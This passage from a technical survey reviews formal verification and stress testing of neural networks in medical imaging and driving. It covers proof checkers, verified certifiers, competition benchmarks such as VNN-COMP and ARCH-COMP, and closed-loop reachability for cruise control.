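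The checker has to be reliable too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating point, so its calculations can have rounding errors. Researchers have written another checker in Imandra, a language that supports exact calculation and proofs about programs. *PICID* (2025) identifies only one formally verified checker for neural networks, and says it is restricted to small networks because it doesn't support basic shortcuts that verifiers use. PICID instead writes its proofs in Alethe, an existing format that general-purpose checkers support.

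Proofs also take a lot of memory, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that some verifiers have to switch off optimisations to produce them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes steps that the final argument doesn't use. This made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and generally added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. VNN-COMP's organisers want to require proofs eventually. Checking a proof would expose a false "holds" caused by a bug in the verifier, but the proof would still apply only to the network in the file, which may differ from the one on the device.

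### Verifying the certifier itself

Some researchers verify the program that issues the guarantee instead. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, began by finding three flaws in an existing certifier by Leino and colleagues. That program calculates a number L that limits how fast one class's lead over another can change as the image changes. If the lead is greater than εL, no change of size ε can alter the answer. (Size here means the square root of the summed squares, as in randomized smoothing.)

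The first flaw was a bug in the calculation of L. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which barely changes the network's behaviour. The certifier then calculated far too small a value of L and reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust to changes of size 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples of that size for 8,682 of the certified images. The second flaw made the certifier approve any output in which all the scores were equal, although a tie is the least robust output possible. The third was a rounding problem that turned L into zero for networks with tiny weights, so even the smallest lead was enough for certification.

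Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement verifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover that checks code against a written specification. The verifier calculates with exact fractions, and the proof covers its code as well as the formula. It works only for networks of fully connected ReLU layers, and its developers acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain.

*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProveSound, which checks a certifier's mathematical rules, such as the straight line that a verifier draws above a ReLU. A developer writes the rules in a short specification language, and ProveSound tries to prove that they give valid limits for networks of any depth. This can catch a wrong formula before anyone programs it, but ProveSound doesn't check the much larger programs that apply the formula.

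George and colleagues developed TorchLean to address differences between the network that runs and the one the verifier analyses. A developer defines the network once in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, and uses that definition both to run the network and to check limits that outside verifiers supply. The proof does not cover the fast routines for graphics cards, which George and colleagues label as unverified.

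### Rounded weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, often eight, so that a network fits on a small device. The quantized network has different weights, so a proof about the original doesn't automatically apply to it. NNV's latest version includes a method, ModelStar, that gives each weight a range instead of a single value and calculates limits for every network within those ranges.

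Eight-bit weights can take 256 values, spaced about 0.4% of the full range apart, so rounding moves a weight by at most 0.2% of the range. Tumlin and colleagues let the weights in one layer of a digit classifier vary by that much and proved that 69 of 100 test images kept their correct label. An earlier method proved this for 13. The result for the other 31 images was "unknown". The experiment varied one layer at a time, but a manufacturer would normally quantize every layer, and varying several makes the calculation much slower. ModelStar also doesn't model the fixed-point arithmetic that many small devices use.

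### Proofs written by AI

Verifying ordinary software used to take so much expert work that few developers attempted it. Tobler and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a program correct takes about ten times the effort of writing it, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* calls direct verification of a mature neural network verifier close to infeasible. This is changing because AI systems now write machine-checked proofs about conventional software, as Anthropic reported in October 2026.

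The same approach could help with the conventional code around a neural network. An AI system might prove that a proof checker accepts only valid proofs, that an export program preserves the network's calculation, or that a device always adds numbers in the order the verifier assumed. Such proofs would remove some of the errors described above, but they wouldn't tighten the bounds a verifier computes on a large network's outputs or show that the input region it checks includes the corner cases that matter.

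## What has been found and proved in medical diagnosis models?

Published results on medical models range from full proofs about networks with a few hundred parameters to probabilistic guarantees about networks with millions. Hashemi and colleagues obtained the guarantees for the larger networks by applying conformal reachability to two medical networks and one that labels street scenes.

### Lungs, retinas and street scenes

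All three are segmentation networks, which label every pixel. The two medical ones are U-Nets, a common design that shrinks an image in steps to capture its overall content and then enlarges it to draw the outlines. One outlines the lungs in chest X-rays, and the other labels retinal scans from OCTA-500, a dataset made with a technique that images the eye's small blood vessels. The street scenes come from CamVid, a set of video frames filmed from a moving car.

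| Dataset | Image size | Parameters | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | 512 × 512, grey | 14.8 million | 5.6 min |
| OCTA-500 | 304 × 304, grey | 5.5 million | 9.8 min |
| CamVid | 720 × 960, colour | 12.5 million | 18.3 min |

Each run used 8,000 calibration samples and gave a probabilistic guarantee with 99.9% coverage and 99.7% confidence. Hashemi and colleagues averaged their results over 200 test images. The running time depended mainly on how long the network took to process an image, and hardly at all on the size of the region.

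They used two kinds of input region. The first lets every pixel vary at once. For the retinal scans, it limits how much each pixel can change, and for the other two datasets, it limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. One of the limits for CamVid was 0.59, which is about a tenth of one brightness step per value if the change is spread evenly over the 2.1 million values in a frame.

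The second kind darkens randomly chosen pixels that are brighter than 150 on the scale from 0 to 255. The number of darkened pixels rises from about 1% to 6% of the image, or from 2,621 to 15,726 pixels in an X-ray. The darkening reaches full black, with a perturbation size of 5/255. Lowering a pixel above 150 by 5 would not make it black, so 5/255 is apparently the width of the range, and every chosen pixel ends up between 0 and 5. In that case, every scan in the region has thousands of nearly black specks, and the region doesn't include the original scan.

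The method classifies a pixel as robust if it keeps its original label throughout the calculated output set, non-robust if it has a different label throughout, and unknown if the set allows more than one label. The network assigns the original label, so if it misses part of a lung, the method can still classify every missed pixel as robust.

Hashemi and colleagues measured how tight the calculated ranges were on a single CamVid image with 6% of its pixels darkened. They ran the network on a million random images from the region and recorded each output's lowest and highest values. The observed ranges added up to 53% of the calculated ones. About 3 runs in a million fell outside the calculated ranges, far fewer than the 1,000 the guarantee allows. Wide ranges keep the guarantee valid, but they can cause a pixel to be marked "unknown" even if its label never changes. The true ranges may also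 be wider than the observed ones, because random samples seldom reach the extremes. The team did not repeat this check on the medical networks because a million runs take a long time.

### Why the exact methods ran out of memory

The verifiers α,β-CROWN and NNV (in its non-probabilistic mode) ran out of memory on all three networks. The computer had 48 gigabytes of graphics memory and 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Hashemi and colleagues attribute this to the size of the models and of the perturbations.

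NNV's star sets store one direction for each value that can vary, and each direction is an array as large as the image. For a 512-by-512 X-ray with 15,726 varying pixels, the directions contain 4.1 billion numbers, or about 16 gigabytes at four bytes each. A layer with 64 channels at full resolution, which is typical of U-Nets, would need 64 times as much memory, about a terabyte, and every unstable neuron adds another direction.

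Methods like CROWN work backwards from the outputs, and a segmentation network has an output for every pixel. A full table linking 262,144 output pixels to as many input pixels has 69 billion entries and takes up 275 gigabytes. Processing the outputs in groups uses less memory but requires many more passes through the network. Conformal reachability avoids these tables because it needs only ordinary runs of the network. But its guarantee is about randomly placed specks and random noise, and an unlucky or deliberate arrangement of the same specks could still change the outline.

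### Proofs about genes and patient records

Full proofs are possible for networks that take a short list of measurements as input. Naseer, Hasan and Shafique (2023), in *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation*, verified two such networks by model checking, a technique that checks a rule in every state a system can reach. The number of states usually grows too fast for this to work on neural networks. Their earlier program, FANNet, included noise in the inputs as part of the system's states. Its successor, FANNet+, puts the noise into the rule instead, which leaves only three states for a network with two classes. The change made checking up to 8,000 times faster, cutting some checks from hours to seconds.

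The first network distinguishes two types of leukaemia, acute lymphoblastic (ALL) and acute myeloid (AML). It has 141 parameters and reads the activity of five genes, which the researchers selected from 7,129. The second, the heart network, has 622 parameters and uses 13 patient attributes to predict whether blood vessels are narrowing. The property being checked is that a network's answer stays correct when each measurement changes by up to a given percentage of its value. For the heart network, only the four attributes with continuous values may change. The table gives the number of test patients with each verdict.

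| Network | Largest change | Holds | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | 11% | 32 | 0 |
| Leukaemia | 20% | 29 | 3 |
| Leukaemia | 30% | 27 | 5 |
| Leukaemia | 40% | 24 | 8 |
| Heart disease | 2% | 31 | 5 |
| Heart disease | 5% | 28 | 8 |
| Heart disease | 8% | 26 | 10 |
| Heart disease | 10% | 23 | 13 |

With a time limit of five minutes, none of these queries ended in "unknown". Each returned either "holds", which is a proof, or "violated", which means a failure was found. Naseer and colleagues compare FANNet with a test of every possible combination of noise, which suggests that the noise moves in fixed steps. If so, the proofs cover those steps but not the values between them.

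The heart results are the most clinically worrying in this group. For 5 of 36 patients, a change of 2% or less in the measurements reverses the prediction. If one of the measurements is a blood pressure of 130 mmHg, 2% is less than 3 mmHg, and two readings taken a few minutes apart often differ by more. The leukaemia network tolerates larger changes, but its 11% margin is useful only if repeated measurements of the same sample normally differ by less than that.

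Naseer and colleagues also used FANNet+ to collect as many counterexamples as possible within the time limit and looked for patterns in them. Even with a lot of noise, the leukaemia network rarely mistook ALL for AML, and most of its errors went the other way. About 70% of its training patients had ALL, so the researchers suspect that the imbalance biased the network towards ALL. The heart network, whose training data were split 55 to 45, showed a milder bias. An engineer could use such a pattern to decide which patients to collect more data from. However, the number of counterexamples depends on where the model checker searched, so it can't be treated as an error rate.

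The proofs are also more certain than the accuracy of the network they describe. The leukaemia network misclassified two of its 34 test patients, an accuracy of about 94%, which is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 20%.

### Pneumonia and organs in 28 by 28 pixels

Most demonstrations on medical images use MedMNIST, a public collection of labelled images for testing methods. Its standard images are 28 by 28 pixels. *Verification and Validation for AI* (2023), a tutorial series from MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, uses a network that detects pneumonia in MedMNIST's chest X-rays. MathWorks lets every pixel change by up to 5 in either direction and checks the network's answer by abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes intervals and zonotopes.

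VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a similar tutorial from the research group behind NNV, uses a network that identifies the organ in a single CT or MRI slice. To save time, the program works in three stages. It first checks that the network classifies the original slice correctly, then runs the network on two altered slices, one with every pixel at its lower limit and one with every pixel at its upper limit. If the network misclassifies either one, that altered slice is a counterexample and the check ends. Only slices that pass both stages go on to the slow calculation.

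These tutorials teach the procedure but are weak evidence of how often it succeeds on clinical networks. Their images also show far less detail than a radiologist sees. If a chest X-ray covers 40 centimetres, each of the 28 pixel columns covers about 1.4 centimetres, so a lung nodule one centimetre across can fit inside a single pixel. A network can still recognise widespread pneumonia at this resolution, but a proof about that network doesn't apply to the one that reads the original image.

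### Bias fields in MRI

MRI scanners often make one side of an image gradually brighter than the other, although the tissue is the same. Radiologists call this smooth distortion a bias field. *VHU-Net* (2025), which describes a program for removing it, gives the usual model:

r = b ∘ f + n

Here f is the undistorted image, b is the bias field, n is noise, r is the image the scanner records, and ∘ means multiplication pixel by pixel. To turn the bias field into an input region, an engineer has to limit its strength. *Enhancing MR Image Segmentation with Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2021) uses

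x_bias = x ∘ Φ(c), with |Φ(c) − 1| ≤ ε at every pixel.

The list c contains one number for each point of a coarse grid laid over the image, and the field Φ varies smoothly between the grid points. If every number in c is zero, Φ equals 1 everywhere and the image does not change.

This region suits faint lesions much better than a region of independent pixel changes. Suppose a lesion has brightness 106 and the tissue around it 100. With ε = 0.1, the field can darken that part of the scan by 10%, to 95.4 and 90. The lesion remains visible because a smooth field multiplies neighbouring pixels by almost the same factor. In the second section's example, independent changes of only 3 steps per pixel erased a lesion of the same contrast. An engineer can therefore allow much larger changes in a bias-field region and still trust the expert's label.

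*Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* translates such fields into network operations, so that an ordinary verifier can analyse them. The translation is simplest when Φ is a weighted sum of fixed smooth patterns B₁, B₂, and so on. The altered image is then

a₁(x ∘ B₁) + a₂(x ∘ B₂) + …

The image x and the patterns are fixed, so each altered pixel is a linear function of the weights a₁, a₂, …. An engineer can add this formula as a layer in front of the classifier and let only the weights vary. *Enhancing MR Image Segmentation with Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation* instead defines c as logarithms of the field, which suits a gradient search but would add exponentials to the verifier's calculation.

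*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes a benchmark of this kind. Each combined network had 363,000 parameters, 45,000 nodes and only 16 inputs. The inputs could vary by 0.06, and verifiers had five minutes per query. The benchmark shows that verifiers can handle the mathematics of bias fields, but its images were CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, so it contains no proof about MRI scans.

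Training can make these proofs easier. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, found that interval bounds are often very loose for bias fields. One likely reason is that intervals treat the pixels as independent after the first layer, which discards the smoothness of the field. Their alternative method tracks how the values depend on the inputs. Networks trained with it were more accurate than networks trained with intervals and had up to 31% higher certified robustness.

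Even a proof on real MRI scans would leave out the noise term n. Adding noise to the region gives every pixel its own free value again, which removes the advantage of having only 16 inputs.

### Three-dimensional scans

CT and MRI scanners produce 3D volumes, which take more memory to verify than 2D images. A small volume of 128 by 128 by 128 voxels (3D pixels) has 2.1 million values. If all of them can vary, a star set needs 2.1 million directions with 2.1 million numbers each, or about 18 terabytes for the input alone.

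*Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation* (Stuart, 2025) uses TensorStars, a set description designed for U-Nets that process volumes. The sets over-approximate the network's outputs, so proofs that use them are sound, but some true properties will remain unproved. A straightforward implementation scaled badly, so Stuart moved the tensor operations to graphics processors to speed it up.

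Tumlin and colleagues also extended NNV to volumes, and list three-dimensional medical models among those it supports. Their published test used a much smaller model, which classified four-frame videos of handwritten digits. NNV fully proved local robustness for 7 of 10 videos at 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255, in about 36 seconds each on average, and returned "unknown" for the other three. A CT scan with hundreds of slices would be much harder to verify, because every extra frame adds directions to the set.

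Researchers also have to decide what a verifier should prove about an outline. The first aim of the project in *Generative Neural Network Verification in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Johnson, Oguz and colleagues, 2024) is to develop formal specifications for segmentation and for networks that generate images. Stuart proposes a new measure of robustness for the same purpose. The share of unchanged pixels is easy to compute, but a doctor may care more about whether a tumour's measured volume stays within 5% or whether a small second tumour disappears.

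### A filter for medical chatbots

The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP, described by Kaulen and colleagues, includes a network intended to help prevent chatbots from giving harmful medical advice. A language model called Sentence-BERT converts each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 30 entries in this benchmark. A small network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units then classifies the embedding as positive or negative.

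For each positive sentence, the designers generated variants with the same meaning by changing characters, swapping words, and having the language model Vicuna rephrase the whole sentence. The input region is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variants, and the property requires the network to classify every point in the box as positive.

The benchmark pairs this network with a second one of the same design, which recognises people asking whether they are talking to a robot. It has 1,080 queries across the two networks, each with a 20-second limit. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all of them, proving the property for 433 and finding failures for the other 647. Many of those failures may not correspond to any sentence, because a box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners and most of it is empty when it contains only a handful of rephrasings.

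The 433 results are full proofs, but they cover only a small part of a chatbot, a network with about 4,000 parameters. They don't cover Sentence-BERT, so a new rephrasing whose embedding falls outside the box may get the wrong class. They also don't cover the chatbot's reply. Unless something else checks that reply, the chatbot could recommend ten times the right dose of a drug even when the filter correctly recognises the question.

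### Attacks and stress tests

Searching for failures takes much less computation than proving their absence, so researchers have attacked a wider range of medical networks than they have verified. *Model-Based and Data-Driven Strategies in Medical Image Computing* (2019) noted that formal verification was much harder for neural networks than for some traditional models, and that recent work had concentrated on attacks instead. It added that changes too small to see could mislead medical networks too.

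Many of these attacks change pixels independently, but a search can also use realistic changes. *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation* (2020) looks for the bias field that most disturbs a network's outline. It computes the gradient with respect to the grid points c instead of the pixels, interpolates between them to get a smooth field, and rescales the field to stay within the permitted strength. The search then adjusts a few dozen numbers instead of tens of thousands. The paper adds the resulting images to the training data, which helps repair the network.

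*Is Mamba Reliable for Medical Imaging?* (Saber Latibari, Nazari and colleagues) tested Mamba, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence, on several MedMNIST tasks. The tests used gradient attacks, missing patches, noise, blur, and faults in the hardware that runs the network. Testing hardware faults is useful because proofs about input changes assume that the weights stay as the developer set them. Flipping a single bit in the exponent of a stored weight can multiply the weight by an enormous factor, changing it far more than the rounding errors that NNV's ModelStar covers.

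Stress tests can also reveal errors that the usual score misses. *Robustness of Transformer-Based Fluence Map Prediction Under Clinically Realistic Perturbations* (2026) tests networks that plan treatment rather than diagnose, by predicting how intense each part of a radiotherapy beam should be. The paper compares each plan with a reference by image similarity (1 means identical) and by error in energy. Under a severe bias field, a network called UNETR scored 0.64 for similarity and a plain convolutional network scored 0.66. Their energy errors were 10.0 and 14.9, so the convolutional network's plan looked slightly better but was about 50% worse by the measure closer to the patient's dose.

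According to the same paper, energy errors increase with the strength of the bias field. Its figures support this for only two of the four networks tested under both mild and severe fields. The errors of the other two fell slightly. The paper's comparison between the two scores is better supported.

Medical vision-language models take a scan and a written question as input and reply in text. None of the proofs or guarantees above applies to them. Tumlin and colleagues acknowledge that NNV can't yet analyse attention, the operation most of these models depend on, and even the smaller version of MedGemma is far larger than any network in VNN-COMP. For now, evidence about corner cases in vision-language models has to come from attacks and stress tests. Both are harder to design than they are for a classifier, because the question can vary as well as the scan, and someone has to judge whether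 a free-text answer is wrong. Words printed on the scan are another risk, because the model may read them as part of its instructions.

### Which changes happen in a clinic

An attacker who wants to mislead a hospital's neural network has to alter the image between the scanner and the network. Someone with that access could often change the written report instead. Some people may have a motive, such as supporting a false insurance claim, but deliberate attacks are probably much rarer than new scanners, and a new scanner affects every patient scanned on it from the first day.

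In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam argue that regions in which each pixel changes independently have very little direct relevance to medical imaging. VeriVITAL recommends scanner noise, bias fields, and changes in contrast and brightness instead. A proof that lets each pixel change independently within a given range also covers any bias field that stays within that range, but provable ranges are usually only a few brightness steps wide, and scanners can differ by much more.

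By this standard, the percentage changes that Naseer and colleagues allow are among the more realistic regions, since laboratory values vary between measurements. The randomly blackened pixels in the lung X-rays are less realistic. Faulty detector elements can cause black specks, but these specks stay in the same places from image to image, and the scanner's software normally fills them in. Bias fields are realistic for MRI, but the competition results for them concern photographs.

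Scanner software can also change the image. Many MRI scans now record only part of the usual data to save time, and a neural network may fill in the rest. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, list sensitivity to unfamiliar data and instability among the main problems of such networks. If a reconstruction network removes a small lesion, the diagnostic network receives an image of healthy tissue, and even a correct proof that it answers "healthy" for all similar images would not help the patient.

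No single formula describes a change of scanner, because contrast, noise, sharpness and slice thickness can all change together. A hospital could measure the combined effect by imaging the same object on both machines, then choose an input region large enough to contain the differences. Pathology laboratories already scan the same real specimens on different machines, but repeating a CT scan this way would expose a patient to extra radiation. The hospital would have to use an artificial test object instead, which may not reproduce the lesions the network has to find.

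## What has been found and proved in driving models?

Most driving software separates perception, which turns camera images into a description of the road, from control, which steers, accelerates and brakes. A control network may take only a few distances and speeds as input, so verifiers have proved much more about control than about perception. The proofs about perception concern small images or highly simplified scenes.

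### Traffic signs

Postovan and Erașcu trained three binarized networks to classify road signs. Most weights and intermediate values in these networks can only be +1 or −1. A binary weight takes one bit instead of 32, so the largest network needs 226 kilobytes instead of 6,932. This reduction in memory suits the small, low-power computers in vehicles.

| Image size | Parameters | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
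|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1.78 million | 96.5% | 88.2% | 81.5% |
| 48 × 48 | 0.91 million | 95.3% | 87.8% | 83.9% |
| 30 × 30 | 1.01 million | 81.5% | not tested | not tested |

All three networks were trained on German photographs. The foreign test sets contain only types of sign that also appear in the German data, so the lower accuracy comes from how the signs and photographs look. The verification queries cover only German photographs in which each pixel changes by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 grey levels, so they leave out realistic corner cases such as a Belgian sign that the network misclassifies.

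Each of the 45 queries had a limit of 480 seconds. No tool proved any property in VNN-COMP 2023 or 2026. The counterexample counts in the table come from Postovan and Erașcu for 2023 and from Ladner and colleagues for 2026.

| Tool | Violated, 2023 | Wrong or unsupported, 2023 | Violated, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 39 | 3 | 36 |
| NeuralSAT | 31 | 4 | none |
| Marabou | 18 | 1 | did not enter |
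| PyRAT | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | did not enter | 22 |

The 45 queries cover only nine photographs, three per network, each tested at five values of ε. A counterexample for one value of ε is also a counterexample for every larger value. Since 36 of the 45 properties fail, at least five of the nine photographs must have a counterexample within 3 grey levels, a change that a driver would hardly notice.

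Two details make these failures less alarming. The queries allow fractional pixel values, so some counterexamples may be images that an ordinary file cannot store. A tie between two classes also counts as a violation, and ties are more likely in the 30 × 30 network because its scores are whole numbers. Even so, the results do not support a claim that these classifiers are robust. Postovan and Erașcu chose the designs for accuracy and small size, and 96% accuracy did not ensure robustness.

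The proofs are missing because binarized units are harder to approximate closely than ReLUs. A ReLU's approximation error shrinks along with the region. If its input lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the upper line is never more than 0.05 above the true output. A binarized unit jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, so over the same range its output can still be either value. Reducing ε leaves fewer units undetermined, but the outputs of those that remain are as uncertain as before.

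The jump also makes rounding errors more serious. A sum very close to zero can come out positive on one machine and negative on another, which flips the unit's output. This may explain some of the nine wrong or unsupported answers in 2023, although Postovan and Erașcu were still looking for the cause when they published.

They know of one other verification project on German signs, OccRob, which checks partly hidden signs. This is much closer to the branch in front of a stop sign. But OccRob's networks had between 70 and 1,300 neurons and no convolutional layers, and its developers used only part of the German dataset.

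### A detector for very small images

Unlike a sign classifier, which needs an image already cropped to the sign, a detector has to find objects in the whole scene. VNN-COMP's YOLO benchmark is the main test of whether verifiers can handle detectors. Its network returns 25 numbers for each of 845 candidate boxes: four for the position, one for confidence and 20 for class scores.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT proved 64 each, and PyRAT proved 50. No tool found a counterexample. The best count in 2025 was 61, and the tools have now nearly solved this benchmark. SuperSimple, which tries only a quick proof without splitting, proved 8, so most of the proofs needed more than a single pass of bound propagation.

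The network's designers made these proofs easier by replacing the main part of YOLOv2, an older detector, with a much smaller network and training it on adversarial examples. The images are 52 by 52 pixels, and a 1,920 by 1,080 camera frame has 767 times as many pixels. If a camera with a 60-degree field of view fed this detector, each pixel would cover about 0.9 metres of a scene 40 metres away, so a pedestrian half a metre wide would be narrower than one pixel.

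The properties also cover only the network's raw output. Detectors normally pass their candidate boxes to a conventional program that discards duplicates, and an error there could remove the correct box. The probabilistic guarantee described earlier for this detector has the same limit. A proof for a production system would have to cover the duplicate-removal program as well as a much larger network.

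In another detector benchmark, cctsdb_yolo, only two input values vary. Four tools settled all 39 of its queries, with 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples.

### Whether the box is in the right place

The YOLO property requires a box that identifies the object, but driving also depends on where the object is. The usual measure of a box's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes don't overlap. Many tests count a detection as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

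A verifier can use bounds on the four edges of a predicted box to calculate a minimum IoU. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 20 pixels wide and 50 high, and the verifier has proved that each predicted edge is within 2 pixels of the true one. The IoU is lowest when the predicted box is 2 pixels too small on every side, which makes it 16 by 46. It then covers 736 of the true box's 1,000 pixels, so the IoU is at least 0.736 and the detection counts as correct.

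Bounding the shared and combined areas separately gives a much lower limit. The shared area is at least 736 pixels and the combined area is at most 24 × 54 = 1,296, so the limit is 0.57. But no box can be both small enough to reach the first bound and large enough to reach the second. Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds inside a network because it also ignores how values depend on each other.

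The property is harder to satisfy for distant pedestrians. If the true box is 8 by 20 pixels, edges that are each 2 pixels off can leave a predicted box of 4 by 16. The IoU is then 64/160, or 0.4, and the detection fails. A proof for nearby pedestrians therefore provides little assurance about distant ones, even if the network places the edges equally well in both cases.

### Steering commands

The best results on a steering network come from the aircraft-taxiing benchmark in VNN-COMP, which uses the image generator described in the second section. The generator and controller together have 203,000 parameters and four inputs. In 2026, eight verifiers settled all 60 queries, proving 59 and finding a counterexample for one.

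Each query asks whether the steering command stays close to a simple linear formula. If x is the list of inputs and f(x) is the command, the property is

Ax + b + U₁ ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + U₂,

where A and b define the formula and U₁ and U₂ set the margins. This is more useful than it first looks. Once the property holds, an engineer can replace the network with the formula, plus an uncertain error between U₁ and U₂, and analyse the vehicle's motion without calculating the network's bounds again.

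For a car, the acceptable margin of steering error depends on how long the error lasts. If a car with 2.8 metres between its axles is driving at 20 metres per second and its front wheels point 1 degree too far to the left, it moves about 1.4 millimetres sideways during one frame of a 30-frame-per-second camera. If the error lasts a full second, the car ends up 1.25 metres to the left, enough to take it out of its lane on many roads.

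Neither a proof that each steering command is within 1 degree of the right one nor DeepTest's tests on recorded frames can distinguish the two outcomes. To do that, a verifier has to track how the car moves as it carries out the commands.

### Following the car through time

Closed-loop reachability calculates every state that a vehicle could reach under a network's control. The state is a list of numbers such as position, speed and acceleration. A verifier starts with a set of possible states and repeats three steps:

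1. Calculate limits on the network's command for every state in the set.
2. Use the vehicle's equations of motion to find all the states it could reach before the next command.
3. Check that none of these states is unsafe, and use the states at the end of the interval as the next starting set.

The second step also has to cover the time between commands. A car could come too close to another and move away again within one interval, and checking only the start and end of the interval would miss it.

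Errors can grow very quickly in this loop. Suppose a car starts up to 1 metre to either side of the lane's centre, and its controller halves the distance at every step. If the car's offset is e, the correction is u = 0.5e and the new offset is e − u = 0.5e. After ten steps, the car is within a millimetre of the centre.

A verifier that uses separate intervals tracks that the offset e lies between −1 and 1 and the correction u between −0.5 and 0.5, but it does not track that a positive offset always gets a positive correction. Its interval for e − u therefore runs from −1.5 to 1.5, and it grows by half at every step. After ten steps it reaches about 58 metres in each direction, although the real car is almost exactly in the centre.

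The solution is to express the command as a function of the state, as CROWN's lines do. If the verifier bounds u to within 0.01 of 0.5e, the new offset also lies within 0.01 of 0.5e. The limit then settles at 0.02 metres, because each step halves the old error before adding a new 0.01. This works well because the controller steers the car back towards the centre. If the motion spread states apart by 10% per step, an early error would grow 117-fold in 50 steps.

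### Adaptive cruise control

The standard example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed but slows down behind another vehicle. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools handled it in this year's ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for closed-loop verification with 12 benchmarks. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons. It takes the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, and returns an acceleration command c every 0.1 seconds.

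The car's real acceleration a follows the command with a short delay. With speed v, it changes at the rate

−2a + 2c − 0.0001v².

The last term represents air resistance. The car ahead obeys the same equation and starts to brake, with a constant command of −2 metres per second squared. The property requires that for the next five seconds

distance ≥ 10 + 1.4 × (the car's own speed).

The cars start 79 to 100 metres apart. The rear car travels at 30 to 30.2 metres per second and the front car at 32 to 32.2. All four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, proved the property. The table gives their times for this benchmark and two related tasks.

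| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Simple car driving to a target | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | no result | 7.1 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | no result | not proved |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, set-based training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |

The cruise-control proof is sound, but the property is so easy to satisfy that proving it doesn't show the network brakes in time. The equations show that a car which ignored the vehicle ahead and held its speed would also satisfy it. In the worst case, that car would still be 67 metres behind after five seconds, when the rule requires only 52. It would come too close between six and seven seconds, after the period the proof covers. The proof does rule out some bad controllers. For example, one that kept commanding an acceleration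 of 2 metres per second squared would leave a gap of about 47 metres where the rule requires about 65.

The range of speeds is narrow too, but that is easier to fix. Covering speeds from 20 to 40 metres per second for both cars, in slices of 0.2, would take 10,000 runs. JuliaReach could finish these in less than an hour and a half, provided the other slices are no harder. Some slices would contain real failures, because a fast car behind a slow one may not be able to keep its distance. The results would help an engineer decide when the system should not switch on.

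VNN-COMP 2026 also had a cruise-control benchmark, with 50 queries about one network. α,β-CROWN reported that 34 properties held, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each got credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, α,β-CROWN must disagree with each of the other two on at least one query. None of the three lost points, probably because of the competition's tolerance rule for counterexamples that fall just short of a violation.

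In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues trained small networks, with 30 to 90 hidden neurons, to copy the cruise-control function of a production car. They proved some design requirements with star sets. Their verifier, NeVer2, can treat each neuron exactly or approximately, so an engineer can use more computation where precision matters most.

Demarchi and colleagues had no driving simulator, so they drew a million training examples for each setting at random. They sampled the car's speed from 0 to 50 metres per second and, independently, the relative speed of the vehicle ahead from −50 to 50. As a result, the vehicle ahead is driving backwards in a quarter of the examples and travelling at more than 180 kilometres per hour in another quarter. Sampling this broadly exposes the network to rare combinations but leaves fewer examples of ordinary traffic.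 The researchers verified only the network's commands, not the car's motion, and assumed that the rest of the development process is rigorous.

### Where closed-loop proofs stop

The ARCH-COMP controllers are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and 12 inputs each. The verdicts in 2026 were almost the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach became much faster on several benchmarks.

More steps make a proof harder even when the network is tiny. The cruise-control benchmark takes 50 control steps, while a benchmark in which a cart balances a pole takes 500, because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. CORA could prove the cart benchmark only after the starting range was cut to 40% in each of its four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the original set. In a spacecraft-docking benchmark, simulated runs looked stable, but the set of possible states CORA calculated grew too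 large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear safety rule, since the controller and the spacecraft's motion are both fairly simple.

Training can make a controller easier to verify, as it does for image classifiers. In the obstacle-avoidance task, the second controller was trained on whole sets of states instead of single ones. CORA verified it about 180 times as fast as it verified the ordinary controller. CROWN-Reach split the starting region into 25 pieces for the set-trained controller and 640 for the ordinary one.

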